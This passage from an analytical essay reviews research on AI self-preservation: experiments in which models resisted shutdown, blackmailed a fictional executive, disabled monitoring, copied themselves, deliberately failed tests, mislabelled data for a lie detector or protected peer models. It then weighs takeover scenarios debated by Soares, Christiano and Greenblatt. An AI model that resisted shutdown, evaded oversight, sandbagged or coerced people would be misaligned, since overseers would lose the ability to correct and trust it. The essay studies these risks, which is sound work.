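Other changes had the opposite effect. In the original scenarios, the work typically had about a 30% chance of getting done without the agent. When the scenario provided a reliable fallback, the share of cases that cited the task fell by half, to about 6%, while the share that cited the agent's own fate did not change. Both kinds of change lower V, the value of survival in the decision rule, but the fallback reduces the harm to the agent's work, while the other kind reduces the harm to the agent. A developer who addresses only one of these will leave the agent with the other reason to protect itself.

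The reasons an agent states may not be its real ones. For one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the researchers could read the reasoning the model wrote before it replied. That reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation episodes, but the agent told the person so in only 17 of those 35. At least for this model, the reasons it gave people understate the role of survival.

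Pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the outcome affects the agent give better evidence. In one pair, an agent labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In a second pair, the agent took a knowledge test and deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to its deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. These differences are hard to explain unless the consequences for the agent affected its behaviour.

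Two other pairs suggest a motive other than survival. When a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The benchmark counts keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation because the agent could have told the person about the notes instead. But an agent that does this to save patients' notes gives some weight to others' welfare, and making it care more about people would presumably make it resist more.

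The remaining pair concerns a budget cut. An agent had to mark which services were essential enough to keep, and one service did not qualify. When that service was the agent itself, it bent the rule or marked itself as essential in 51% of episodes. When the service was an ordinary software tool, agents protected it in 64% of episodes, and none cited their own fate. The difference is not statistically significant, but the results show that a high rate of self-protection can come from a general reluctance to cut things, so the 51% rate alone is not strong evidence of a survival instinct.

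### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known earlier experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one test, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Across the tests, most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar.

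The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, which created one of the four conditions for dangerous self-preservation: the agent has no easier way to be safe. The experiment shows what some models do when that condition holds, but provides little evidence of how often it would hold in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) contrasts such engineered dilemmas with a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent misaligned motives, at roughly 16%.

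Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it had described the scenario as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it had called it a test. This could mean that models behave better when they think somebody is checking, or that they don't take the threat seriously once they recognise that the dilemma is invented. It could also mean that whatever leads a model to call a situation real makes blackmail more likely.

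SurvAIval gives less support to the idea that models misbehave only when they fail to notice a test. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, two of the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, wrote in at least 95% of episodes that they were probably being tested. Kimi K3 still showed self-preservation in 29% of episodes, and Qwen3.8-27B in 48%. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

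Whether a model tries to protect itself can depend heavily on how its goal is worded. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it was due to be replaced or that its overseers were monitoring it. Chin reports that o1 tried to disable the monitoring in about 5% of tests and to copy itself in about 2%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1% of tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. When prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing, and businesses' real prompts almost never contained such language.

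Training can reduce the behaviour as well. Chin describes a later Anthropic study in which training on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and says that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Chin considers this a fix for one symptom, because Anthropic later found other bad behaviour in high-risk tests. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since the other behaviour included helping a user commit fraud, which needs no motive of self-defence.

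### Shutdown scripts and unclear instructions

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simpler experiment. They first reported results in 2025 and published the full study in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

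Thorstad doesn't find it surprising that the models resisted shutdown, since they had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The results from changing the instructions are more informative. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

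Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models might not understand what to do. As Thorstad describes their reanalysis, they told three leading models to comply by continuing to the next problem and letting the script run, and the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was so that the developers could wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. If these models had been protecting their existence, this reason should have increased their resistance.

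Some evidence fits this explanation less well. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Palisade team found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased resistance among models that already resisted shutdown. Chin puts Grok 4's resistance at about 90% even when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else, far above the 2% that Thorstad reports. The location of the instruction may account for that gap. *The Law of Stop* quotes Schlatter and colleagues as finding that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, rather than in the user's message. The words are equally clear in either place, but a model might treat the user's request to finish the problems as the more specific instruction, so ambiguity could explain part of this result too.

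Ambiguity therefore seems to account for most of the results with the shutdown scripts. Thorstad adds that the cases that persisted came largely from one model out of thirteen, doing one kind of task. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the results in SurvAIval, where the agent's behaviour changed when only the consequences for the agent were changed. A model that had misunderstood its instructions would have no reason to resist deletion more than restriction.

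### Orders to stop during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied the question in more ordinary work and tried to remove the ambiguity. Elliott Thornley, whose theorem predicts that many agents will interfere with a shutdown button, is a co-author. The researchers took records of coding tasks, inserted an order to stop at one of ten points, and looked at what the agent did next. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, ten insertion points and six versions of the order.

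The agents failed to stop when ordered to in 0.8% of tests on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also sorted the explanations that non-compliant agents gave, and the agent's own survival was not among the main reasons. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% called the order suspicious and 22.0% put the task first. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason, and 14.4% described the work as nearly finished. When one order to stop included a notice that the agent had used most of its computing budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

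In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses were closer to clerical errors, because the agent agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. In 60.8% of the non-compliant responses, the agent had already confirmed that the order was genuine, which makes those failures harder to excuse.

Before adding the signature check, the researchers sent the same orders as plain text that the agent could not verify. They also planted fake stop orders in files the agent read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench were as follows.

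| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

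Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23.0% of the shutdown orders when it could not check the signature, and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance in tests without such a check may therefore be ordinary caution about instructions from strangers. An agent that obeys any written instruction to stop is also a problem, because anyone who can show it text can switch it off.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation in SurvAIval, at 64%, but failed to stop in only 1.1% of these Terminal-Bench tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani and colleagues measured shutdown resistance in the strict sense, where a system acts to avoid being turned off after someone has told it to stop, whereas in SurvAIval a person leaves the decision to the agent. A model can be very good at obeying direct orders and still judge badly when its own survival is at stake, so the low rates in *ShutdownMod* are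 reassuring only where people keep the decision and give the order in time.

### Protecting other systems and resisting successors

Models may also act to keep other models running. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes did so without being asked. In the scenarios Kahn describes, a model at a fictional AI company has to assess another model or manage the files that contain it, and doing the job faithfully will lead to the other model's shutdown. Some models inflated the other model's scores, disabled the shutdown process or copied the files elsewhere.

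Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model with which it had a good working history in 99.7% of trials. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when another model was present, compared with 1% when alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and calling the shutdown unethical. The prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, so DeepMind's explanation for the earlier experiments doesn't apply to these results.

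*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reproduced the main findings with five of the models, then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who might lose their job. The models protected the human and the AI at rates that did not differ significantly, which allows a simpler reading than an alliance between machines. Potter and colleagues consider the possibility that the models learned from training that removing a colleague is a kind of harm and applied the lesson too widely. They also mention role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data and a genuine motive to preserve colleagues. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

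In a study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, agents had to monitor a partner and switch it off if necessary. They tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report that relies on the German newspaper *Bild*. Attempts were more common when the shutdown looked more final, which resembles the effect of deletion in SurvAIval. One agent compared switching off a system to killing if its memory or identity would be lost. The researchers attribute the behaviour to arguments and patterns in the training data, and do not think it shows consciousness. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), which introduces an interview with a member of the team, instead describes the 38% as agents sabotaging their own shutdown. If AOinform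 describes the set-up correctly, the figure measures how often agents tried to protect a partner and shouldn't be used as a rate of self-preservation.

Matteo Migliarini and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a model faces replacement by another. In *Quantifying self-preservation bias in large language models*, they asked models to judge the same upgrade from different positions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, a model's verdict could change depending on whether it was the one being replaced, and models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better.

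A modest bias would produce that pattern. Suppose a model adds 3 points to its own score when comparing itself with a successor. It will reject a successor that is 2 points better and accept one that is 10 points better. An agent that cared only about the work would accept both. Such a bias does little damage while the alternatives are close, and SurvAIval suggests that it may not matter much in practice, since telling agents that a better successor was available had no significant effect on how often they blocked the outcome. But the pattern comes from a test in which models gave opinions about a replacement, which they could do without giving anything up. It doesn't show what a model would do to other people to keep its place.

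### What the behaviour says about motive

If a model is playing a part, its behaviour in a test may depend on how closely the test resembles a story. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen3.8-27B's behaviour in SurvAIval looked more like acting out an assigned role than protecting itself. It kept returning to the goal it had been given and planned to hide its actions in 17 of its 26 self-preservation episodes with available reasoning. Kimi K3's reasoning was mostly about the people who depended on it. The same self-preservation score can thus come from quite different processes, which may respond differently when the stakes or surroundings change.

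In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 to examine how much such experiments can establish. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property in question, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence gives some support but has serious gaps. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small.

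No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The sample may also overstate the danger, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. Newer work addresses some of these problems. In *ShutdownMod*, outside AI judges had much more difficulty recognising tests as tests when they were based on real developers' conversations than when they were based on benchmarks. A more realistic setting makes the behaviour more believable, but it still doesn't show the motive behind it.

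Long-term planning is another gap in these tests. A SurvAIval episode lasts at most 20 turns, and *ShutdownMod* mainly tests the response to a single order, so neither could reveal an agent that cooperates for months while making itself harder to remove. Chin cites Palisade's view that current models could not plan well enough on their own to carry out a serious self-preservation strategy. That view was about models from 2025, and it is not safe to apply it to systems that can now work for much longer without help.

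### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gefährlich ist Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2026) attributed the attack to software trying to cheat on a test.

If that is right, the agents broke into an outside company's systems without wanting to hurt anyone, and the case is good evidence that capable agents can do damage without hostility. It is not evidence that they will do damage to survive, because wanting to cheat on a test is a different motive, even though a developer might use the test result to decide what happens to the system.

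### When the harm is large

Thorstad's main objection to the shutdown-script study is that letting the model keep running would not have significantly harmed anyone. Blackmail is serious, but very far from a catastrophe. To infer an existential risk from these results, we would need to know whether a system that resists shutdown when little is at stake would still resist when doing so would cause enormous harm to others, that is, as L grows in the decision rule.

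*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) provides some direct evidence for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Jaipersaud and Creager first had the model judge which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harmful acts was more severe, for a series of pairs. They used the answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. Then they combined goals and harms into conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm, and measured how strongly it leaned towards each option.

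The two scores together explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back from the analysis. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and less likely when the harm was more severe. These effects added together on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of doing the harm to the chance of refusing. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of choosing harm in some conflict. Making the goal more important by one unit of log-odds raises this chance to 27%. Making the harm one unit more severe instead lowers it from 12% to 5%.

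This is mildly encouraging, since the model becomes less willing as the harm gets worse. But under a purely additive pattern, a sufficiently important goal could offset any harm on the scale. The most severe harms in the study were on the order of 100 deaths, so it does not show whether the pattern continues up to the death of everyone. It also does not show whether a model that compares harms in words would act on the comparison when it had real power. Finally, the study concerns goals that someone assigned to the model, so it is more relevant to survival as a means of finishing a task than to survival as an end in itself.

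Jaipersaud and Creager also show how a low rate of harmful behaviour can mislead. They split it into two parts:

rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

A model with a 5% rate of harmful action could have reached a decision in every run and refused in 95% of them, or reached one in only 10% of runs and chosen harm in half of those. In the simulated workplaces tested, low rates came mostly from runs that ended in neither harm nor refusal. A more capable agent would presumably reach the decision more often, and its rate of harmful action would rise unless it also refused in a larger share of those cases.

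Better experiments could fill some of these gaps, but probably not the largest one. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under conditions that closely match the real situation. An experimenter can offer a model a fictional chance to save itself by sacrificing a city, but the model may refuse because it recognises the fiction or accept because it is playing a part.

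## Harm without an attack: using up or displacing what others need

A town that pumps more and more groundwater to protect itself against drought can dry up its neighbours' wells without attacking them or wishing them harm. A very powerful agent could harm everyone in the same way by taking the energy, land or materials people need to live. An indifferent agent gives the neighbours' loss, L in the decision rule, a weight of zero.

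States and leaders can cause a lot of harm this way, but they need other people to grow food and run power stations. The extreme version of the argument is therefore about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

### How much safety is enough?

Suppose an AI system keeps copies of itself in separate places and dies only if it loses them all. Accidents destroy each copy with probability 0.1 per century, independently of the others, so with n copies the system's chance of surviving the century is 1 − 0.1ⁿ. If survival is worth 100 to the system, as in the earlier examples, the copies have the following values.

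| Copies | Chance of surviving the century | Value added by the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

Each new copy adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. An agent with other uses for the materials would stop at some point. If the materials for one copy are worth 0.5 to it in other uses, it builds three, because the fourth adds only 0.09. An agent that cares only about its chance of surviving has no other use for the materials, so it never has a reason to stop using them. It might switch from copies to distance, stored fuel or defences, which at some point would protect it better, because copies don't help against a disaster that hits all of them at once, such as a flaw in their shared software.

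An agent content with a 99.9% chance of surviving the century would stop at three copies even if making more used no resources. But the number of copies it needs depends on the period the target covers. If the agent replaces lost copies at the start of each century, three copies give it only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand centuries, and no fixed number gives it any chance of lasting forever. If it starts with one copy and adds another every century, its chance of lasting forever is about 89%. So in this model, even a modest target requires endless growth if it covers all time.

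A fixed target also limits how much the agent takes but not where the resources come from. If the danger to each copy rises to 50% per century, the contented agent needs ten copies instead of three. Its target gives it no reason to use an empty asteroid instead of somebody's farmland.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied this kind of reasoning to people in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He asks why a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans wouldn't just leave them alone. His argument covers any goal that the AI can achieve better with more resources, including its own safety, so it doesn't require the AI to value survival for its own sake.

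One motive is to get those resources. Plants and animals contain energy, and Soares recalls (without having checked the figure for years) that burning a square metre of the living world yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That isn't much, but an indifferent AI could use both sources, and burning the biosphere would be worthwhile if it yielded more energy than it took to collect. The Sun offers far more energy, and an AI that surrounded it with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, would freeze the Earth by blocking its sunlight.

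Industry can also kill people through its waste heat, even if the AI has no use for anything people own. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AI systems built fusion plants and doubled energy use every year from that level, the waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight after about 13 years. Shedding twice as much heat would make the planet about 19% hotter in absolute temperature, raising the average at the Earth's surface from 15°C to roughly 70°C. This rough calculation holds the greenhouse effect constant, but it shows that growth in energy use alone could make the planet uninhabitable.

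The remaining motive is to get rid of potential competitors. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever for signs of a rival project, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring. The AI would be killing people on purpose rather than as a side effect, though still without hostility. This is the only one of the three motives that concerns the AI's own safety whatever its goals are.

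Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Books That Slay's summary, the book gives similar reasons: people could switch the AI off or build rivals, and the AI's industry could destroy the biosphere. The book adds that a superintelligence would probably prefer automated infrastructure and so would not need human workers.

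*Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the book's website, also includes a parable by Soares about goals that can always use more resources. People who hope to fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations would never decide they had enough and spend a spare galaxy on titanium cubes. Soares expects an AI with strange goals to be just as unwilling to spend resources on human civilisation. A complicated set of goals doesn't prevent this if all of them can absorb more resources.

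### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, replied in the comments on Soares's post. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that Soares had given poor reasons for expecting this. His main complaint was that Soares had not addressed whether an AI would care even a tiny amount about people, which Christiano considered the crux. He argued that a tiny amount could matter because he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

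Most of that gain would come from speed. Keeping the Earth habitable would mean building industry more carefully, which Christiano guessed would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. By a rough calculation, a month's delay would barely reduce how much space the AI could fill. Suppose it sends out probes that spread through space for ten billion years, or about 120 billion months. Starting a month late would shorten their reach by one part in 120 billion. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, they would fill about one part in 40 billion less space.

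Christiano treated the energy in the biosphere as negligible by comparison, and he thought the danger from people was negligible too, at least for a very powerful AI. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it to less than one in a billion.

When sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak preference about them determines whether an agent does it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that created it.

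In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that sparing the Earth would take a similarly small share of resources, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we would be spared just because sparing us takes so little, but a weaker answer to Christiano. Refusing a stranger a gift is very different from killing the stranger to save $77, and most people would pay much more than that to avoid killing somebody.

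### Why Christiano still said 50%

Although sparing people would take very few resources, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thought people were more likely to die for one of three other reasons than because an AI didn't care about them at all.

He considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason. A month's delay is a very small loss for an AI that already controls everything, but it can be disastrous for one that is fighting an equal. Suppose two equally strong AI systems each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share of their total strength falls from half to a third. It loses a sixth of the total, while an AI that already controlled everything would lose one part in 40 billion. An AI with a slight concern for people would accept the smaller loss but not the larger one.

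AI systems only just strong enough to take over might kill many people in the process, either by carrying out threats to make governments back down or because they find no other reliable way to stop people from resisting. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre. Or it might be too impatient to accept a delay, or simply dislike people.

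Two of these reasons depend on the AI being vulnerable, so the reply is less reassuring than it first appears for agents that put their own survival first. Such an agent could spare everyone once it was completely safe, but it might already have killed most people by then.

Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But he expected such an AI to replace people with an altered version that suited it better, which he didn't count as survival. He added that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that whether a real AI would have any such concern was a separate question.

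By that point they agreed on more than the titles and tone suggest. Neither thought that a completely indifferent AI would spare people just because doing so took few resources. They disagreed about w, the weight the AI would give to people, and about whether it would have rivals.

### How slight concern could fail

In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die and there would be a 25% chance of extinction. He called the notes containing these estimates, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, low-effort and speculative. He attributed 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, roughly 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AI systems that wanted to kill people or alter them beyond recognition.

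Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He put the chance that such a motive would not be enough at 20%, which gives a chance of about 70% that the AI would have the motive and that it would be enough. The motive could fall short if the AI was very impatient or racing other AI systems. An AI might also never act on it, as human organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities.

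An AI might also keep people alive for trade, a motive Greenblatt gave more weight than kindness. Some other powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, might reward the AI for doing so. This is much more speculative than the rest of the argument, and less reassuring. One reader objected in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a buyer might be just as happy with people stored as data, which the AI could offer to more kinds of customers.

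Another reader objected that caring slightly about people doesn't imply being willing to give up a small share of one's resources for them. Suppose that to spare the Earth, the AI must give up one galaxy out of the billion it could eventually reach. An AI that valued human survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy would give up around a hundred million stars for us, but it would still let us die because saving us would require giving up a whole galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that would lead an agent to give up a billionth of its resources, however much it has. He said that few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

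Both kinds of concern are possible, and nobody knows which training would produce. Still, the objection shows that Christiano's billionth is not a fixed threshold that every friendly inclination would clear. If the value an AI puts on resources never levels off, its concern for people must be enormous in absolute terms to matter.

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI cared a little about people, its other preferences would distort that care, just as people who want to preserve nature might still want to edit out its parasites. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want", but suppose that it did and spent a billionth of the universe on it. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever.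 It might also decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

This is a strong argument that an AI with only a little concern for people would not give them a good future. It is a less convincing argument that everyone would die, since people survive in several of the listed outcomes. An AI that respected what existing people want, including their wish to stay alive and unaltered, would avoid most of these outcomes. Greenblatt and his critics disagree about whether that kind of respect is natural for an AI to learn or a very narrow target.

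Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic in the comments. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to give up a ten-billionth of its resources. His estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people rose from about 25% to 35%, and he put the chance of near-extinction at about 25%.

### Survival without control

An AI could spare everyone's lives and still cause an existential catastrophe. It could pause for a month to move everyone into shelters, then keep them alive there forever with no say over their future. Christiano's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to think extinction is unlikely than to think an existential catastrophe is unlikely.

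A patient AI could also allow a better outcome at little loss to itself. Greenblatt estimated that leaving the Earth intact and moving industry into space would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and that eventually giving people a whole star would be a far smaller loss to it than the initial delay. If people governed themselves there for billions of years, the result would be harder to call a catastrophe. Soares would still call it one, because of everything else humanity could have done with the universe.

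Soares and Christiano have held to these views in more recent statements. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that "most people could die" as a result.

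In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if people couldn't maintain a habitable environment (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). These dangers, conflict and industrial damage, were among those he described in 2023. He also said a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

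His view has changed most on how soon to expect the danger. He told the audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. These figures estimate the chance of a takeover, whereas his 50% from 2023 was the chance that a takeover would kill billions if one happened.

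### Species that people drove extinct

Extinctions caused by people are a natural comparison, because people have wiped out many species without hating them. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, lived around the Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. Europeans first came across it in 1741, when Vitus Bering's expedition ran aground there and the starving survivors ate sea cows. Over the following decades, fur hunters stopped at the islands to stock up on sea cow meat, and by 1768 the species was extinct.

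The castaways killed sea cows because they needed to, but the hunters who came later did most of the damage. The hunters also had to eat, but they had come to make money from furs, and sea cows were a convenient way to supply the trip. Turvey and Risley (2006) modelled the extinction from hunting records and estimated that people killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate, and that much of the killing was wasteful.

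The Xerces blue butterfly is closer to what Soares describes, because people destroyed it without hunting it. It lived on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco, and the city grew over them. People last saw it in the early 1940s. They needed homes, but they didn't need to build on so many of the dunes. By 2024, enough people cared about the dunes to spend money restoring some of them, but the Xerces blue was extinct, so conservationists could only release a related species, the silvery blue, as a substitute.

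In both cases convenience did more harm than the need to survive. This supports the view that indifference is enough to destroy a whole species, but it says less about self-preservation. The comparison also breaks down in several ways, some of which make the outlook for people better:

- The sea cow hunters may not have known that they could wipe out a species, since naturalists did not generally accept extinction until later. A superintelligence would know.
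- A crew that spared the sea cows would have left them for the next crew. A single AI in full control would not have this problem, although several competing AI systems might.
- Sea cow meat was a large part of what the hunters had to eat, whereas sparing people would cost a superintelligence almost nothing.
- The butterfly lived in one small area. People live almost everywhere and can adapt, so only a change to the whole planet would threaten all of them.

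However, people might be able to build a rival superintelligence, which would give an AI a reason to remove them. The hunters had no such reason to kill sea cows, which could not build anything that threatened humans.

### What would stop it

An agent that depends on people has to keep at least some of them alive. Soares points out that humans keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, while the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars. Today's AI systems need people to make their chips and run their power plants. That dependence protects people only while it lasts, and an agent that puts its survival first has a reason to end it, because relying on people who can switch it off is dangerous. Rulers face a weaker version of the same constraint, because a government funded by taxes needs a productive population. It can manage with far fewer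 people if its revenue comes from minerals instead.

Coexistence that requires little of the agent can also prevent this harm, but a completely indifferent agent will choose it only if it serves the agent's own goals better than the alternatives. People could try to make coexistence the better option. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

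An example shows why the risk aversion matters. Suppose an AI can accept 1% of the world's resources for certain or attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of getting everything. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, from 0 to 100, the deal gives it 1 and the takeover gives it 50 on average. If it is easily satisfied and 1% of resources already gives it 90, the deal gives it 90 and the takeover still averages 50. But the AI has to be averse to losing resources. An AI that was extremely averse to any risk to its existence would never have enough copies of itself, and a contract would satisfy it only if the contract also made it safe.

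The most dependable safeguard is for the agent to care about people, because that can still restrain it after it no longer needs them and has nothing to gain from a deal. It must care about people as they are, and enough to outweigh what it would gain by ignoring them. That gain may be only a month's head start when the agent is secure, but it may be the agent's survival when its existence is threatened.

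## Attack out of fear: when each side only wants to be safe

An agent that fears for its existence may attack others even if it would rather leave them alone. Hobbes gave the classic explanation in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people with no government over them fight for gain, for reputation and out of distrust, which he called "diffidence". Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would "be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but if they only defend themselves, the conquerors will grow until nobody can resist them. So the modest people have to expand too, and Hobbes thought they should be allowed to, because their survival depends on it.

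Hobbes thought rulers were always in this position, keeping guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and he compared them to gladiators watching each other. He thought this mutual fear did less harm among states than among individuals, because an armed state still protects its subjects' work. His argument is less reassuring now than it was in 1651, because a war between states can destroy whole cities in minutes.

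### The security dilemma

Hobbes's argument assumes that a few people like conquest. Herz (1950) dropped this assumption in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. When groups have no authority above them, each has to worry about attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to fear. Herz called this the security dilemma.

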